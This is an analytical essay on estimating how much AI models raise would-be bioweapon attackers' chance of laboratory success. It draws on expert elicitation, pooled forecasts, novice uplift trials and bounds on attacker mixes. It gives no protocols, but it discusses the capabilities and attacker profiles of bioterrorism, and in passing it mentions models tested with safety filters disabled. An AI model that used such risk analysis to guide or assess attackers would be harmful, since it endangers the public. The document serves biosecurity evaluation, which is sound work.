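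*Eliciting a Dirichlet Distribution* (Oakley, 2021) works through a medical example in which an expert judges what proportions of severely infected children in intensive care will recover well, survive with lasting effects, or die. The expert considers each proportion separately, and the analyst finds the Dirichlet distribution closest to all the answers. The example comes from *Eliciting Expert Judgements about a Set of Proportions* (Zapata-Vazquez, O'Hagan and Bastos, 2014), which deliberately asks for more judgements than are needed to fix the distribution. The expert gives a median and two quartiles for each proportion, nine numbers in all, although a Dirichlet for three proportions has only three parameters. The extra answers make the expert think harder and let the analyst check whether a Dirichlet fits.

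*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, points out that when an expert judges each share separately, the judgements almost never match any Dirichlet exactly, because every share has to imply the same α₀. Suppose an expert expects Righetti's mix and puts a standard deviation of 9 points on the share of STEM bachelors. That requires an α₀ of about 20, which limits the standard deviation for PhDs to less than 3 points. If the expert thinks PhDs are probably rare but might turn out to be common, a standard deviation of 10 points may describe that belief better. Matching it takes an α₀ below 1, which raises the standard deviation for bachelors to 32 points, so no single Dirichlet can represent both beliefs.

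Expert judgement can also be represented with a more flexible distribution, such as a mixture of several Dirichlets. A simpler option is to ask experts only for limits they are virtually certain about, such as "PhDs make up no more than half of attackers". Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, build a Dirichlet from limits of this kind. Experts may find this easier than giving exact quartiles for a population nobody has observed.

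### Pooling the answers

If experts don't agree on one distribution, the analyst has to combine their distributions. The simplest way is to average them with equal weights. Roger Cooke's classical method instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Each expert gives a range for every answer, and the expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by a score for how informative the ranges are. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten.

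The weights can become very unequal. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges miss 1 of 10 answers and another's miss 6, with the true answers spread evenly above and below each expert's medians. If their ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets nearly 400 times the weight of the second. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF on the same set of judgements for a clinical trial.

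All of these methods can produce a mix that nobody believes in. Here is an invented example, based on the reviewers' split over technical training, that keeps Righetti's head counts but changes the rates of intent. Expert A thinks that education makes no difference, and so sets the rate at 0.01 attempts per million people a year for every type. Expert B thinks that only people who understand the subject are likely to consider such an attack, and sets the rates at 10 for PhDs, 0.03 for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 0.003 for others.

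| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| Expert B | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Average of the two mixes | 28% | 16% | 57% |
| Mix from the geometric mean of their rates | 3% | 23% | 74% |

Analysts often use the geometric mean when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because an ordinary average depends almost entirely on the largest one. Here it gives nearly the same mix as Righetti's central estimates, a mix both experts would reject. With his assumed gains from AI, average uplift would be about 2 percentage points under A's mix and 14 under B's. The geometric mean gives about 4, which leaves out the possibility that worries B, even though it looks like a cautious compromise.

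Averaging the experts' full probability distributions would preserve their disagreement, because the combined distribution would have two peaks, one around each expert's mix. The peaks disappear if the analyst reports only the mean mix or fits a single Dirichlet distribution to all the answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) uses such a fit for experts' judgements about how materials flow through an economy, choosing the parameters that minimise the squared differences from the experts' combined answers. This method works well when experts differ only in detail. For experts A and B, it would be better to calculate uplift separately under each mix.

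Experts in this field may split into opposed camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, answers about whether any known virus design could start an epidemic fell into two clusters, which is partly why Righetti gave those answers little weight. Publishing each respondent's implied attacker mix alongside the group medians would show whether views of attackers are also split.

### Can anyone score these judgements?

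Some researchers dismiss this kind of work as speculative, and Righetti cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) as an example. The most serious form of this objection is that experts get little feedback on their estimates. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. If the true risk of one were 0.15% a year, there would be a 98.5% chance of none in ten years. If the risk were 1.05% a year, the chance would still be 90%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore provide almost no evidence about which estimate was better.

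In principle, the attacker mix is easier to check than the risk of an epidemic. Righetti's figures imply about 26 attempts per decade even without AI, and investigators could compare the education of the people behind them with the share he assigns to each education level. But many attempts may never become public. He counts about 8 public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some experts he spoke to believed the true number was more than 10 a year.

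Defenders of elicitation can also reply that analysts who refuse to estimate an attacker mix still assume one. For example, applying the results of a novice trial directly to attackers assumes that all attackers are novices, or that training makes no difference to uplift. An elicited mix may be wrong, but others can at least see it and dispute it.

Researchers can also score the experts on related questions that do have answers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues would complete all three core laboratory tasks. They collected the predictions before the trial's results came out.

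| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts for the whole group imply an uplift of 15 points, but the trial found a small difference in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant. Virologists forecast least accurately, although they knew the most about the work. With so few forecasters in each group, the differences between groups could be due to chance. But the result is a reason not to assume that those with the most technical knowledge will give the best estimates of what novices can do.

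Forecasters can also underestimate AI. Most respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey expected AI to take until after 2030 to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. These respondents underestimated AI's performance on a written test, while the later group overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help people in a laboratory.

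Cooke's method could turn scores like these into weights, but the weights would not settle much about the risk. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best had a median estimate of 0.18% for the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of those 15 forecasters' estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range. Learning the trial's result changed opinions only modestly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The spread of opinion narrowed, but Parry and colleagues had also shown people one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may be due to conformity rather than learning.

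Predicting laboratory results is also a different skill from judging who becomes an attacker, so the questions used to test experts on an attacker mix should be about attackers. Experts could predict, for example, what START's researchers will find the next time they fill in missing education records, or how many of the people newly added to the database will have a science degree. The answers would be known within a few years. They would show which experts have an accurate picture of past attackers, but not whether that picture will still hold once attackers have capable AI.

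## Does AI help some kinds of people more than others?

The attacker mix affects an uplift estimate only if AI helps some types of people more than others. With two types, changing the trained share of attackers from s₁ to s₂ changes average uplift by

(s₂ − s₁) × (uplift for trained people − uplift for untrained people)

Based on records of past attackers, and allowing for how AI might change who tries, the share of attackers who are trained could be anywhere from 4% to 93%. If trained people gain 20 percentage points more than untrained people, as in the invented trial, average uplift could vary by 18 points across that range. If they gain only 2 points more, average uplift could vary by less than 2 points.

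Whether everyone gains equally depends on the measure. To test for effect modifiers, researchers usually use the odds ratio rather than percentage points or the uplift ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. If AI doubled everyone's odds, a person with a 5% chance of success would rise to 9.5%, a gain of under 5 points, while a person with a 50% chance would rise to 67%, a gain of 17. So even if a trial found the same odds ratio for everyone, percentage-point uplift could still depend on the mix of attackers.

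### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could not ask other people for help. The researchers randomly gave 77 volunteers access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the ordinary web.

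The volunteers attempted five tasks with harmless materials. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) represented the main work of making a virus, and the trial's primary outcome was completing all three.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
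| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

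Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

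### Who took part

The volunteers came from the Boston area and were 23 or 24 on average. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They averaged below 5 on a survey of laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30, and about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning with a population average of 100.

Besides anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, the trial excluded people who couldn't attend for the full eight weeks. Sessions took up half of every weekday, which presumably ruled out most people with full-time jobs. (The volunteers may resemble attackers in this one respect, given Guarrieri and Meisel's finding about students and the unemployed.)

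Nobody in the trial had a doctorate, and only seven people reported a master's degree. In START's records, 36% of attackers with known education had studied beyond a bachelor's degree. Reweighting the volunteers to match that share would multiply the weight of each of those seven people by more than seven. The estimated uplift for postgraduates would then depend on comparing the three who had AI with the four who did not. An estimate for volunteers whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree would be little better, because, by chance, 12 of them were in the AI group and only 3 in the other.

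### The tests for effect modifiers

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's odds ratio rose or fell as people scored higher on each trait. They did this only for the cell culture results, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. In the table, 1 means that the trait makes no difference, and 0.68 means that the odds ratio is 32% smaller for someone one standard deviation above average than for an average volunteer.

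| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) | χ² | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI use | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 2.43 | 0.12 |

The χ² statistic measures how much better the statistical model fits when AI's effect can vary with the trait. It has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three values does. The researchers also found no sign that AI's effect varied with how often people searched YouTube, although this was behavior during the trial rather than a pre-existing trait.

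Reasoning ability illustrates the difference between predicting success and modifying uplift. Each extra standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of success at cell culture, but it did so by about the same factor with and without AI. (The researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the trial, to 127 people, so it tells them little about those who had dropped out.)

Without AI, people who had used AI more before the trial did somewhat better, and with AI they did somewhat worse. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that AI would raise the success rate from about 48% to 74% for a person one standard deviation below average in prior use, while a person one standard deviation above average would have about a 63% chance either way. The estimates for biology experience show the same pattern, with gains of about 22 points for less experienced people and 4 or 5 for more experienced ones.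 Chance could easily have produced both patterns, but gaps of this size would matter a great deal if they were real.

The trial provides even less evidence about trained biologists. A score of 20 on the experience survey would be more than three standard deviations above the volunteers' average. If the trend among novices continued that far, AI's odds ratio for such a person could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 2.8 times its value for the average volunteer (95% interval). There is also little reason to expect the trend to continue, since a few weeks in a teaching laboratory and several years of research are different kinds of experience.

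### Why a trial this size would miss most effect modifiers

A short calculation shows how little the missing significance means. The standard error of an uplift estimate measures how much it would vary by chance between repeated trials. For cell culture it is

√[0.688 × 0.312 / 77 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76] ≈ 7.8 points

If the researchers split the volunteers into equal halves, such as those with more and less biology experience, and compare the uplift in each, each estimate comes from half as many people. This doubles its variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. The difference between the halves therefore has four times the variance of the overall uplift and twice its standard error, or about 15.5 points.

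To have an 80% chance of finding a significant gap between the two halves, the true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 44 points. Since the average uplift was about 14 points, one half would have to gain roughly 35 points from AI while the other did 8 points worse with it than without it.

| True gap in uplift between the halves | Chance that a trial of 153 people detects it | People needed for an 80% chance |
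|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 2,900 |
| 20 points | 25% | 725 |
| 30 points | 49% | 320 |
| 44 points | 80% | 150 |

(Using each person's exact score instead of two halves would improve these chances somewhat. But the published intervals lead to the same conclusion. AI's odds ratio would have had to change by a factor of about 2.7 per standard deviation of biology experience, or 3.5 for reasoning, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.)

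A trial like this would therefore fail to detect a 20-point gap three times in four, though a gap that size is enough to move average uplift by 18 points across the range of possible attacker mixes. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a 20-point gap and no gap are equally likely. A non-significant result has a 75% chance if there is a 20-point gap and a 95% chance if there is none. That result should lower the analyst's probability of a 20-point gap from 50% to 44%.

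Differences between subgroups are even harder to detect on the full workflow, which is closer to attackers' actual goals than cell culture is. It had only nine successes in total, so comparing subgroups would be close to meaningless. An analyst also can't assume that a trait matters equally for every task. Volunteers got usable step-by-step help with cell culture, but the AI models often gave them wrong answers on the cloning task. A trained biologist might have spotted those mistakes, so training could change uplift in cloning even if it made no difference in cell culture.

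Larger trials would help, but they require a lot of money and work. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap would need nearly five times as many volunteers.

### Would experts gain more or less than novices?

AI may help novices most, because it can replace knowledge they lack. But experts may gain more if people need knowledge to ask AI good questions and notice its mistakes. Righetti's model assumes that PhDs gain 20 points in laboratory success and people without a science degree only about 1, which fits the second argument.

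The first argument can be put in numbers. If AI brought everyone up to the same success rate, the people who started lowest would gain most, and the difference between two people's uplift would equal the difference between their starting rates. Something close to this may happen when people can copy the AI's answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 points. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure fits an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is nearer 3.5.

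On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Experts would gain 6 points if AI also brought them to 28%, but they would have to reach 45% to match the novices' gain of 23 points. Zhang and colleagues never gave the experts AI, so their study doesn't show how much it would help them. They found that AI models working alone often outscored novices who used them, which suggests that some novices failed to make full use of the AI.

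Testers of newer models have reported signs of both patterns. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that several experts independently concluded that the model is most helpful in the areas a user knows least about. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observes that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans.

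The September card also describes a direct comparison between levels of expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that AI let the generalists largely overcome their lack of expertise. However, every team used AI, so the exercise can't rule out that the generalists would have done nearly as well without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried to do it that way.

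### Trials with other groups of people

Few trials have tested anyone but novices, and most have been small. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, which had groups of 8 to 10 people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed the task. The first-attempt uplift of 40 percentage points is far larger than any in the Active Site trial, but with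 five people per group its 95% interval runs from about −16 to 73. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The trial of Claude Mythos Preview is more informative about trained people. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the 6 who had only the internet, so AI helps at least some trained people with some written work. But every plan had failures serious enough to ruin it. Five attempts by the model alone averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the biologists using it.

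Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which the AI company recruited 20 people without scientific backgrounds to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. The ten who used its new model, Beam, scored an average of 0.4, and the ten who used Kimi K3, a competing model, scored an average of 6.6. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial did not measure the uplift from either model. But scores could not fall below zero, so Beam could not have raised the average score in this sample by more than 0.4 points.

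Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1. The high score may have been luck, or this person may have been unusually good at getting help from an AI model. If the second explanation is right, an average over ten people describes neither the one who succeeded nor the eight who scored zero well, and grouping attackers by education would put them all in the same category.

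OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an older study, came closest to comparing types of people directly. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, then randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Accuracy on written tasks rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

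Experts appear from these figures to have gained over three times as much as students, but the difference could reflect their expertise, the more permissive model they used, or chance. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

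### Why comparing separate trials does not help

With so few direct comparisons, it's tempting to line up the trials and read off the uplift for each kind of person.

| Trial | People | Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | AI against web only | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people new to laboratory work | Laboratory, about three days | AI against web only | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on the first attempt |
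| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | AI against web only | Over 17% against about 5% correct |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers, up to five hours | AI against web only | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | PhD-level biologists | Written plan, up to 16 hours | AI against web only | Significantly better plans with AI |
| Reflection | 20 people without scientific backgrounds | Written plan, five hours | One AI model against another | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6 |

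Nobody randomly assigned people to trials, and the trials used different models, tasks, time limits and scoring rules, so comparing the uplift in a trial of experts with the uplift in a trial of novices cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

Those other effects can be very large. Zhang and colleagues gave coding problems to 47 people with backgrounds in science or engineering. Average scores on one task were 17% without AI and 78% with it, while on another they were 58% without AI and 53% with it. Participants in both tasks came from the same pool, but in the second task the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left less for AI to add. Someone who saw only these results and assumed that the two tasks were done by people with different training could mistake an effect of the task for a large effect of training.

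Anthropic's trials show that the problem remains even when the task and the type of participant stay nearly the same. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model is unlikely to have been less helpful. Each group had only ten people, and the first had four days to complete 16 hours of work while the second had three. Anthropic acknowledges that such conditions may explain some of the differences. If they can make a model look worse than its predecessor, they could also make experts seem to gain more or less than novices.

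A trial could measure how AI's effect depends on expertise by recruiting both novices and experts, randomly assigning AI within each group, and giving everyone the same model, task and time. It should recruit equal numbers of each, even if most attackers are thought to be novices. If only a fifth of the volunteers were experts, the trial would need about 56% more people in total to measure the difference in AI's effect between the groups with the same precision. Each person could instead try some tasks with AI and others without it, as ten of the participants did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This removes differences in ability between the two conditions, though in a laboratory people would carry skills from one task to the next.

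None of the trials in the table gave trained biologists a laboratory task with and without AI. Any current figure for how much AI would help a trained attacker in a laboratory is therefore an assumption, and the trials are consistent with trained attackers gaining much more or much less than novices. The essay for METR argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert uplift now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define.

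## What range of uplift fits the plausible attacker mixes?

There is no laboratory trial of trained biologists to draw on, so an average across several types of attacker has to start from assumed success rates, such as those in Righetti's risk model.

| | Laboratory success without AI | Laboratory success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2 |
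| Bachelors | 1% | 11% | 10 | 11 |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

(Righetti also gives 0.05% for others without AI, which would make their ratio 20.)

The transport formula is a weighted sum, so average uplift in percentage points is linear in the attacker mix. Replacing one attacker in every hundred from the "others" with a PhD adds 0.191 points, whatever the rest of the mix looks like. An average also can't fall outside the values it averages, so if an analyst knows nothing about the mix, uplift among attackers could be anywhere from 0.9 points (all "others") to 20 points (all PhDs). By the same reasoning, the ratio must lie between 2 and 11.

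### Why the two measures can disagree

Righetti's head counts and rates of intent imply an attacker mix of about 2% PhDs, 23% bachelor's graduates and 76% others. This mix gives an average uplift of 3.3 points and a ratio of 6.1. If attackers are better educated, with 10% PhDs, 60% bachelor's graduates and 30% others, uplift rises to 8.3 points but the ratio falls to 4.1.

With the better-educated mix, the number of successes AI adds rises from 33 to 83 per 1,000 attackers. The success rate without AI also rises, from 0.6% to 2.6%, so the larger gain is a smaller multiple of the number who would have succeeded anyway.

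The ratio for a mix is an average of the ratios for each type, weighted by each type's share of the successes without AI, not its share of attackers. PhDs are under 2% of attackers in the implied mix, but they account for 53% of the laboratory successes without AI. In the second mix they account for 76%, and their low ratio of 2 pulls the average down. Reporting only the ratio would make the second mix look less worrying than the implied mix, even though AI creates two and a half times as many new successes in it.

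Uplift and the ratio sometimes rise together. If the share of PhDs stays at 1% and the share of bachelor's degree holders rises from 15% to 60%, replacing other attackers, uplift grows from 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points and the ratio from 6.7 to 8.8. Both rise here because AI raises bachelor's degree holders' chance of success from almost none to a substantial one.

### Finding the extremes

Experts who can't name an exact mix of attackers may still be willing to give a range for each group. Suppose they agree that PhDs make up 1% to 10% of attackers, people with bachelor's degrees make up 15% to 60%, and others make up the rest. These ranges allow infinitely many mixes, but only four need checking.

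To see why, we can plot each mix as a point on a chart, with the share of PhDs on one axis and the share of people with bachelor's degrees on the other. The limits on the two shares enclose a rectangle. All the mixes with an average uplift of, say, 5 points lie on a straight line, and those with an uplift of 6 points lie on a parallel line. If the line slides across the rectangle towards higher uplift, the last point it touches is a corner, so the highest uplift is there. The lowest uplift is at a corner for the same reason.

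| PhDs | Bachelors | Others | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 84% | 0.43% | 2.89% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 60% | 39% | 0.84% | 7.39% | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 15% | 75% | 2.23% | 6.40% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.63% | 10.90% | 8.3 | 4.1 |

Uplift therefore lies between 2.5 and 8.3 points, and the ratio between 2.9 and 8.8. Each of these four extremes comes from a different attacker mix, so no single mix is the worst or best case for both measures.

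The ratio's extremes are at corners of the rectangle, even though the ratio is not linear in the mix. The ratio exceeds 5 exactly when success with AI, minus five times success without it, is above zero. That difference is linear in the mix, so if it is above zero anywhere in the rectangle, it is above zero at a corner. The same argument works for any number in place of 5.

This is a linear programme, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. With three types, an analyst can solve it by hand. With thirty types and dozens of constraints, there are too many corners to list, but standard software finds the best one quickly. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) treats a more general version, in which both the quantity and the constraints can depend on people's traits and researchers have to estimate them from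 data.

### Which constraints help most

Constraints can also involve several shares at once. An expert might be confident that attackers include at least as many bachelors as PhDs, and at least as many others as bachelors. Investigators might also know an average, such as the overall success rate of past attackers. Both kinds of constraint are linear, so they fit into the same programme.

| Assumption about the attacker mix | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
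|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 to 20 | 2 to 11 |
| Others at least as common as bachelors, and bachelors as PhDs | 0.9 to 10.3 | 2.5 to 10.9 |
| PhDs 1% to 10%, bachelors 15% to 60% | 2.5 to 8.3 | 2.9 to 8.8 |
| The same limits, and half of attackers are PhDs or bachelors | 5.6 to 6.5 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| The same limits, and 1% of attackers would succeed without AI | 3.0 to 6.7 | 4.0 to 7.7 |

The ordering nearly halves the highest possible uplift because it limits PhDs to a third of attackers, but it has little effect on the ratio.

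If we knew that exactly half of attackers have a science degree, we would know the percentage-point uplift to within one point, but the ratio could still be almost anywhere in its original range. Attackers with a PhD and attackers with a bachelor's degree both gain many percentage points, so the split between them matters less for that measure. But those with a PhD are 20 times as likely to succeed without AI, so the split greatly affects the ratio. If PhDs are 1% of attackers, the ratio is between 6.7 and 8.8, and if they are 10%, it is between 2.9 and 4.1. Researchers who want to narrow the range should therefore choose the measure they need before deciding what to find out about attackers.

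In the last row of the table, once the success rate without AI is fixed, the ratio equals 1 plus the uplift divided by that rate, so the two measures always rank attacker mixes in the same order. In this example, much of the disagreement between them comes from not knowing how often attackers would succeed without AI.

All these ranges treat the success rates for each type as exact, although Righetti is very unsure of them. His 90% ranges for laboratory success without AI are 5% to 50% for PhDs, 0.1% to 4% for bachelor's graduates and 0.005% to 0.2% for others. If the gains in percentage points stayed the same, the ratio for his implied mix would be about 30 with all three starting rates at the bottom of their ranges and 2.7 with all three at the top. The uplift would be 3.3 percentage points in both cases. The ratio is much more sensitive to the starting rates because it divides by a very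 small number that nobody has measured.

### When experts disagree about the limits

Two experts may set different limits on the attacker mix. For example, one might put PhDs at 1% to 10% of attackers and another at 5% to 30%, while both put attackers with bachelor's degrees at 15% to 60%. If the analyst trusts both experts, the PhD share must be between 5% and 10%, which gives an uplift of 3.2 to 8.3 points. If either expert might be wrong, the analyst has to allow for a PhD share of 1% to 30%, and uplift could be as high as 12.1 points.

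Manski shows that when ranges are combined by taking their overlap, the narrowest one may not affect the result most. In his example, data from three doctors put a survival rate at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three doctors' patients have the same true rate, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The first range is the narrowest, but removing it would not change that result. Likewise, a cautious expert who gives a wide range can contribute more than a confident one, if the wide range rules out values that no other expert has ruled out.

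An analyst who has set no limits on the attacker mix can start from the study's volunteers. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every group that makes up at least a chosen fraction of the volunteers and find the one with the worst average effect, which for misuse means the highest uplift. In effect, this caps each type's share of attackers at its share of volunteers divided by the chosen fraction.

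In the invented trial from the beginning, 20% of volunteers had training and gained 30 points, while the rest gained 10. If attackers resemble a group that makes up at least half of the volunteers, at most 40% of attackers have training, and uplift is at most 18 points. If they might resemble a group as small as a fifth of the volunteers, they could all have training, and the limit rises to 30. Choosing the fraction still requires judgement, and Jeong and Namkoong recommend a smaller one when participants are unrepresentative. The method also can't account for types of people who never took part.

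### Separate shares for separate traits

Righetti notes that analysts could classify attackers by wealth or "agenticness" (roughly, how good someone is at pursuing a goal without direction) as well as by education. Combining two traits creates four types, and experts may know how common each trait is without knowing how often the two occur together.

Suppose one panel judges that 25% of attackers have a science degree, and another that 40% are highly self-directed. The share with both traits can't exceed 25%, because only 25% have a degree. It could be zero, because the two groups add up to only 65% and need not overlap. In general, if the shares with each trait are a and b, the share with both lies between

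max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

These are called Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who in 1951 formalised an idea that George Boole had suggested in 1854. The table applies them to attackers, using invented uplift figures for each type.

| | Both traits | Degree only | Self-directed only | Neither | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in points | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2 | |
| Shares with the least overlap | 0% | 25% | 40% | 35% | 5.6 |
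| Shares if the traits are unrelated | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 7.2 |
| Shares with the most overlap | 25% | 0% | 15% | 60% | 9.6 |

Even if both panels are exactly right, average uplift could be anywhere from 5.6 to 9.6 points. Analysts often multiply the two shares to get the middle row, which assumes the traits are unrelated. If experts believe only that self-directed people are at least as likely as others to have a degree, the range narrows to 7.2 to 9.6 points.

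The overlap affects the average only because the two traits reinforce each other. A degree adds 8 points of uplift for people who are not self-directed, but 24 points for people who are. If it added 8 points for everyone, people with both traits would gain 14 points, and all three rows would give the same average of 5.6. So before asking experts how traits overlap, an analyst should check whether there is any reason to think they interact. Three traits produce eight types of people but only three separate shares, one for each trait. The range usually widens as a result, though a linear programme can still find it.

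A related problem is that a trial may not have recorded one of the traits. In *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*, Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) derive bounds from the fact that subgroup effects must average to the effect the trial measured. They assume that the trait is equally common among otherwise similar people in the trial and in the target population, and that people with the same traits respond alike in both.

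In the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, average uplift on the cell culture task was 13.6 points. If 80% of the volunteers were self-directed, uplift among them must have been between −8 and 42 points, since the other 20% could have shifted the average by at most 20 points either way. If only 20% were self-directed, their uplift could have been anything from −100 to 100 points, the full possible range. The average therefore narrows the range of uplift for people with a given trait only if the trait is common among the volunteers.

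### Types missing from the trial

The trial data place no limit on uplift for a type of attacker that no trial included. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) divides the target population into people who are well represented in a study, thinly represented or absent. More participants would improve the estimate for the thinly represented, but a study of any size cannot estimate the effect on people absent from it.

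Uplift in percentage points must be between −100 and 100, so a type of attacker with no uplift estimate widens the range for the average by 200 points times its share of attackers. Suppose the novice trial's uplift of 13.6 points on cell culture applied to every attacker except trained biologists, whose uplift is unknown. Average uplift would be between 11.3 and 15.3 points if trained biologists made up 2% of attackers, and between 2.2 and 22.2 points if they made up 10%.

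The range narrows if we assume that AI doesn't make trained biologists perform worse on average. If they make up 10% of attackers, this assumption raises the bottom of the range from 2.2 to 12.2 points. But it needs justification, because people sometimes follow bad advice from an AI model.

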